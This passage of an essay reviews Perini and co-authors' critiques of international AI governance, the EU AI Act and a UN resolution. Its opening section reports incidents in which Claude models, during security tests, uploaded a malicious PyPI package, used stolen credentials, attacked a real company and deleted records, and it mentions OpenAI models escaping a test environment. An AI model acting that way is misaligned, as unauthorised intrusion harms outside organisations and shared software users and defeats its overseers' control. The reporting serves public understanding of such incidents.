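Misaligned AI has caused real damage since Perini and her co-authors wrote, when it was reasonable to call most talk of it hypothetical. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

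In the tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

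In July the company had called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that they were misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

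Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they had done. The company had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate. The incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they show that a model can cause harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted, despite instructions and pre-release testing.

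Other organisations reported similar problems. Anthropic noted that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. The British government set up the institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, so some of the technical safety work that Perini and her co-authors found too narrow has helped document a present harm.

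Evidence of the harms they emphasised has also grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use Claude for influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud, among other things.

The break-ins don't clearly fit any of the 2024 categories. "Value misalignment" covers only what a chatbot says, and cybersecurity harm is defined mainly as attacks on a model or by malicious people. The break-ins fit the three levels better. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which could harm individuals, and a malicious package on PyPI threatens a resource that programmers everywhere share.

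## Why do she and her co-authors think international AI governance has fallen behind?

Although companies, academics, governments and civil society groups around the world had worked on AI standards and policies before ChatGPT appeared, Leslie and Perini (2024) argued in *Future Shock* that an international governance crisis followed its release. People were increasingly worried about how hastily companies were releasing generative AI, and regulators had few effective ways to respond. The article came out in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in May 2024 and seems to be the only one Perini has written with David Leslie alone.

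The phrase "future shock" in the title comes from a 1970 book by the American writer Alvin Toffler. He thought that too much change in too short a time could disorient people much as culture shock does, except that a traveller can go home. Queen Mary University of London, where Leslie is a professor, described future shock as a society's struggle to adapt to very rapid change. Leslie and Perini apply the idea to the institutions meant to govern AI.

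### Why the preparation wasn't enough

They blame the crisis partly on a lack of readiness, and name four failures:

- Authorities did not fully enforce existing laws on data and digital technology, including intellectual property and data protection.
- Regulators lacked the capacity to deal with AI.
- The process for writing standards for trustworthy AI was not democratic enough.
- Companies used talk of ethics to avoid real constraints ("ethics washing"), and some governments helped them by deregulating.

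Copyright is a good example of the first failure, because the law is much older than generative AI. Nicola Solomon, who chaired the Creators' Rights Alliance, complained at an event for the journal's special issue that companies had taken creative work without proper payment. She wanted licences, payment and openness about what they use. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her book can't do much until she confirms it, so her legal rights may not help her if the company keeps its training data secret.

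Leslie and Perini think two kinds of growth made these failures acute. First, AI models grew, using more data and computing power than earlier ones. Their training data is too large for anyone to inspect properly, the models are hard to understand, and they develop abilities that smaller models lack. The cost of computing has also risen steeply. Second, companies rapidly put generative AI into many products, which exposed far more people to its faults and gave others more chances to misuse it.

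These two problems make each other worse. A regulator with a handful of specialists might be able to investigate one product at a time, but thousands of products can be built on a single foundation model, and a fault in that model may spread to all of them.

### From computing power to control

The other part of Leslie and Perini's explanation is that a few large technology corporations essentially controlled the data, computing power and skilled people needed to build a leading foundation model. This gave the corporations disproportionate influence over how fast generative AI developed and in which direction, and their commercial aims led them to hurry. Leslie and Perini warn that, without outside checks, such power could become still more concentrated. For example, a company can spend its income from one model on the next, while a university without enough computing power can neither build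 a rival nor easily test the company's claims.

I find one step in this reasoning doubtful on its own terms, namely the move from concentration to haste.

A company with no rivals could take its time. The rush after ChatGPT looks more like a race between several rich companies, each afraid that another would get ahead. If so, adding competitors might speed up the race, and a rule that binds every company would do more to slow it down. Concentration better explains why people outside the companies had so little say.

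The list of failures suggests several remedies: enforce existing laws, give regulators more expertise, open up the writing of standards and replace voluntary promises with duties. According to Queen Mary University of London, speakers at the special issue's launch in June 2024 made similar demands, calling for international cooperation, investment in AI safety research and regulation in the public interest. Leslie said that the possible use of generative AI as a weapon needed immediate attention. Queen Mary's *Future Shock*, an account of the launch, lists Perini as a speaker and as a Research Associate at the Turing, a post previously recorded in her 2023 author note.

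Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risk, also spoke and called for treaties to ensure that companies develop only safe systems. Perini and her colleagues had presented their criticism of the focus on catastrophe earlier that month. People who disagree about which harms matter most can evidently still agree that binding international rules are needed.

*Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, a related article by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues that Perini did not co-write, compares the rhetoric of the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process with their results. Officials spoke of a turning point in history but produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch national safety institutes. The article's main question is who controls the means of producing advanced AI and sets its agenda.

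### AI as an ecology

Perini returned to that question as second author of *Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence* (Domínguez Hernández, Perini and colleagues, 2025), which takes a longer-term view. The paper describes large-scale AI as an "ecology" of actors, practices and unequal flows of resources. All six authors had worked on the 2024 paper about the harms of foundation models.

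The actors in an ecology like this include chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers, the people who label data, and governments. Practices are what they do, such as mining, collecting data or training a model. The flows are unequal because data, labour and minerals come from many places, while a few companies collect much of the profit. The word "ecology" emphasises that these parts depend on each other.

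Perini and her co-authors trace the connections using infrastructural inversion, a method from the social study of infrastructure. People usually notice infrastructure only when it fails, but this method examines it first. For a chatbot, that means starting with the data centre, its electricity and water supply, the contracts for computing power and the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

This is why they object to rules about safe deployment. In the ecology paper, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that much of the international agenda now focuses on how to release and use AI safely, while the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the extraction of data and labour remain unresolved. A safety test on the finished model would not reveal any of these problems, just as it would not reveal the mining described in the 2024 paper.

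*Future Shock* is about the unprecedented scale of generative AI and the speed of its arrival. Perini and her co-authors correct that emphasis in the later ecology paper, arguing that new AI systems are not unprecedented, because companies build them on existing infrastructure, market relations and historical inequalities. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for instance, had large cloud computing businesses well before ChatGPT. Both accounts can be true, since established companies may be building AI at a new scale. But they have different implications for policy, because regulators mostly need to catch up if speed is the main problem, whereas acting faster with the same limited powers would leave much of the problem unaddressed if it is older market power.

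According to *Understanding AI and power*, governments might overlook this history because research and national agendas tend to present AI as an autonomous force whose progress is inevitable. Officials who see it that way are more likely to ask how society should adapt than who is making the decisions.

### Four places to intervene

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues propose four "governance imperatives":

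1. Decentralise AI infrastructure, so that fewer essential resources are in the same hands.
2. Pursue environmental and epistemic justice through "pluriversal" governance. Epistemic justice means treating people fairly as sources of knowledge, and pluriversal means making room for several ways of understanding the world.
3. Govern data and data work across borders.
4. Strengthen international coordination, participation and solidarity.

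In an invented example of the third, a company in California pays a contractor whose workers in Kenya rate a chatbot's answers, and a hospital in France later buys the chatbot. European rules can require the developer to test the product, but those tests don't show what the raters earned or whether anyone helped them after they had read violent text all day. Kenyan labour law protects the workers, but Kenyan inspectors may have no power over the Californian company that set the price and the deadline. If only Kenya tightens its law, the contractor can move the work elsewhere.

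Governments could require the AI company to name its contractors and take some responsibility for their working conditions. The hospital could ask for evidence of decent pay before it buys. Several countries could agree on minimum standards, so that companies have less reason to move the work elsewhere. But companies can hide subcontractors, hospitals have little time to check them, and countries that compete for the work may not want to raise its price.

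Decentralisation is harder to judge. *Dismantling AI capitalism* argues for public and collective ownership of the technologies that produce AI. It also warns that breaking up large technology companies could be counter-productive, because social media platforms are powerful partly because they connect everyone. That argument applies less well to chatbots, which can be useful to one person even if nobody else uses the same one. The better objection for foundation models is that several small organisations may each be unable to afford the training that one large company can.

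*People's Compute* (2025) proposes design research that would make AI infrastructure more democratic, with designers working for groups of people rather than individual users. Someone would still have to pay for the chips and electricity. Wider access also conflicts with safety, because as more organisations become able to train powerful models, it gets harder for regulators to check them all.

The second imperative has a different weakness. *AI ethics through a decolonial lens* supports bringing non-Western knowledge into AI ethics, but concedes that more diverse knowledge and languages will not be enough without changes to AI's geopolitics and business models. A government could consult many more communities and still leave every important decision with the same companies. The four imperatives therefore make more sense together than separately.

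### Have governments caught up?

Europe has made the most direct attempt to close the enforcement gap. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, roughly the EU's term for foundation models. It can also restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These powers go well beyond the voluntary commitments of 2023, but the Commission has yet to show how it will use them.

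The EU's AI Act also covers more than deployment. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It does not set pay or working conditions for data workers, so it only partly addresses the ecology paper's criticism.

The United Nations' agenda has moved closer to the one Perini and her co-authors wanted. The Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026, with thirteen states from four UN regions as sponsors. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany describes it as the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights.

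The resolution applies international law to the design and development of AI as well as its use. Its preamble mentions decent labour standards, the environment, languages with little digital data and gaps between countries. It also calls for technology transfer and access to open models so that developing countries can participate fully in discussions about AI. These concerns are similar to the ecology paper's, though nothing suggests that the paper influenced the resolution.

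Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. One limit is that Human Rights Council resolutions are not legally binding, and the council cannot fine companies. The resolution calls on states to consider human rights when they write their own rules and to take appropriate measures, which lets reluctant governments do little.

Some governments openly resist international governance of AI. The World Academy of Art and Science reports that the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance. Weeks later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI governance. The academy also notes that China and the United States, the leading competitors in AI, can veto action in the Security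 Council.

This is a problem for any explanation based mainly on shock. An unprepared government may improve with time and better advice, but one that opposes international control will not. Leslie and Perini partly allow for this by including deregulation and geopolitical concentration among the causes. Their fourth imperative calls for solidarity, which depends on governments that may see little to gain from it.

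### Is control still concentrated?

Falling prices have weakened one part of the argument about corporate power, because universities and small companies can now afford AI capabilities that were expensive when Perini and Leslie wrote.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, are Chinese and only months behind the strongest public models. Users who dislike an American company's terms therefore have an alternative. They can also keep their data on their own machines, which gives them some of the independence advocated in the ecology paper.

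But cheap access to last year's AI capabilities does not necessarily give people influence over next year's. Training the most advanced models still takes enormous data centres. In their 2024 paper, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues noted that the most prominent foundation models came from large, well-financed companies because of the resources needed to produce them, and that Microsoft and Alphabet also substantially funded other firms. The developers of the leading open models also choose when to release them and what to train them on.

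So Leslie and Perini's claim holds up better for the pace and direction of the most advanced AI than for access to AI in general. Lower prices may increase some of the harms described in the ecology paper, if people use so much more AI that its total demand for electricity and water rises.

### Responses and rival explanations

Published criticism of *Future Shock* is hard to find. The ecology paper came out only in 2025, so other scholars have had little time to respond to it in print. The June 2024 launch shows some interest in the special issue, but Leslie led the event, so it is weak evidence of how independent readers judged the article.

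*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) doesn't address Perini's work but reaches a different conclusion, defending "doing less". It argues that the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, can already deal with new technology. It also argues that predictions about technology are unreliable and that early legislation has hidden drawbacks, such as biased enforcement by governments. Leslie and Perini would presumably agree that existing law matters, since they complain that authorities failed to enforce it. But a court works best when someone can show a loss and identify who caused it. Slow damage to an ecosystem in another country often meets neither condition, and a national judge has limited power over what happens abroad.

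Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more hopeful about crises, arguing that an AI crisis could lead to significant international governance if decision-makers have prepared well. Its case studies suggest that crises are most productive when institutions, technical expertise and monitoring systems already exist. It treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. This supports Leslie and Perini's emphasis on readiness and gives governments a reason to train regulators and build monitoring systems even while a treaty looks out of reach.
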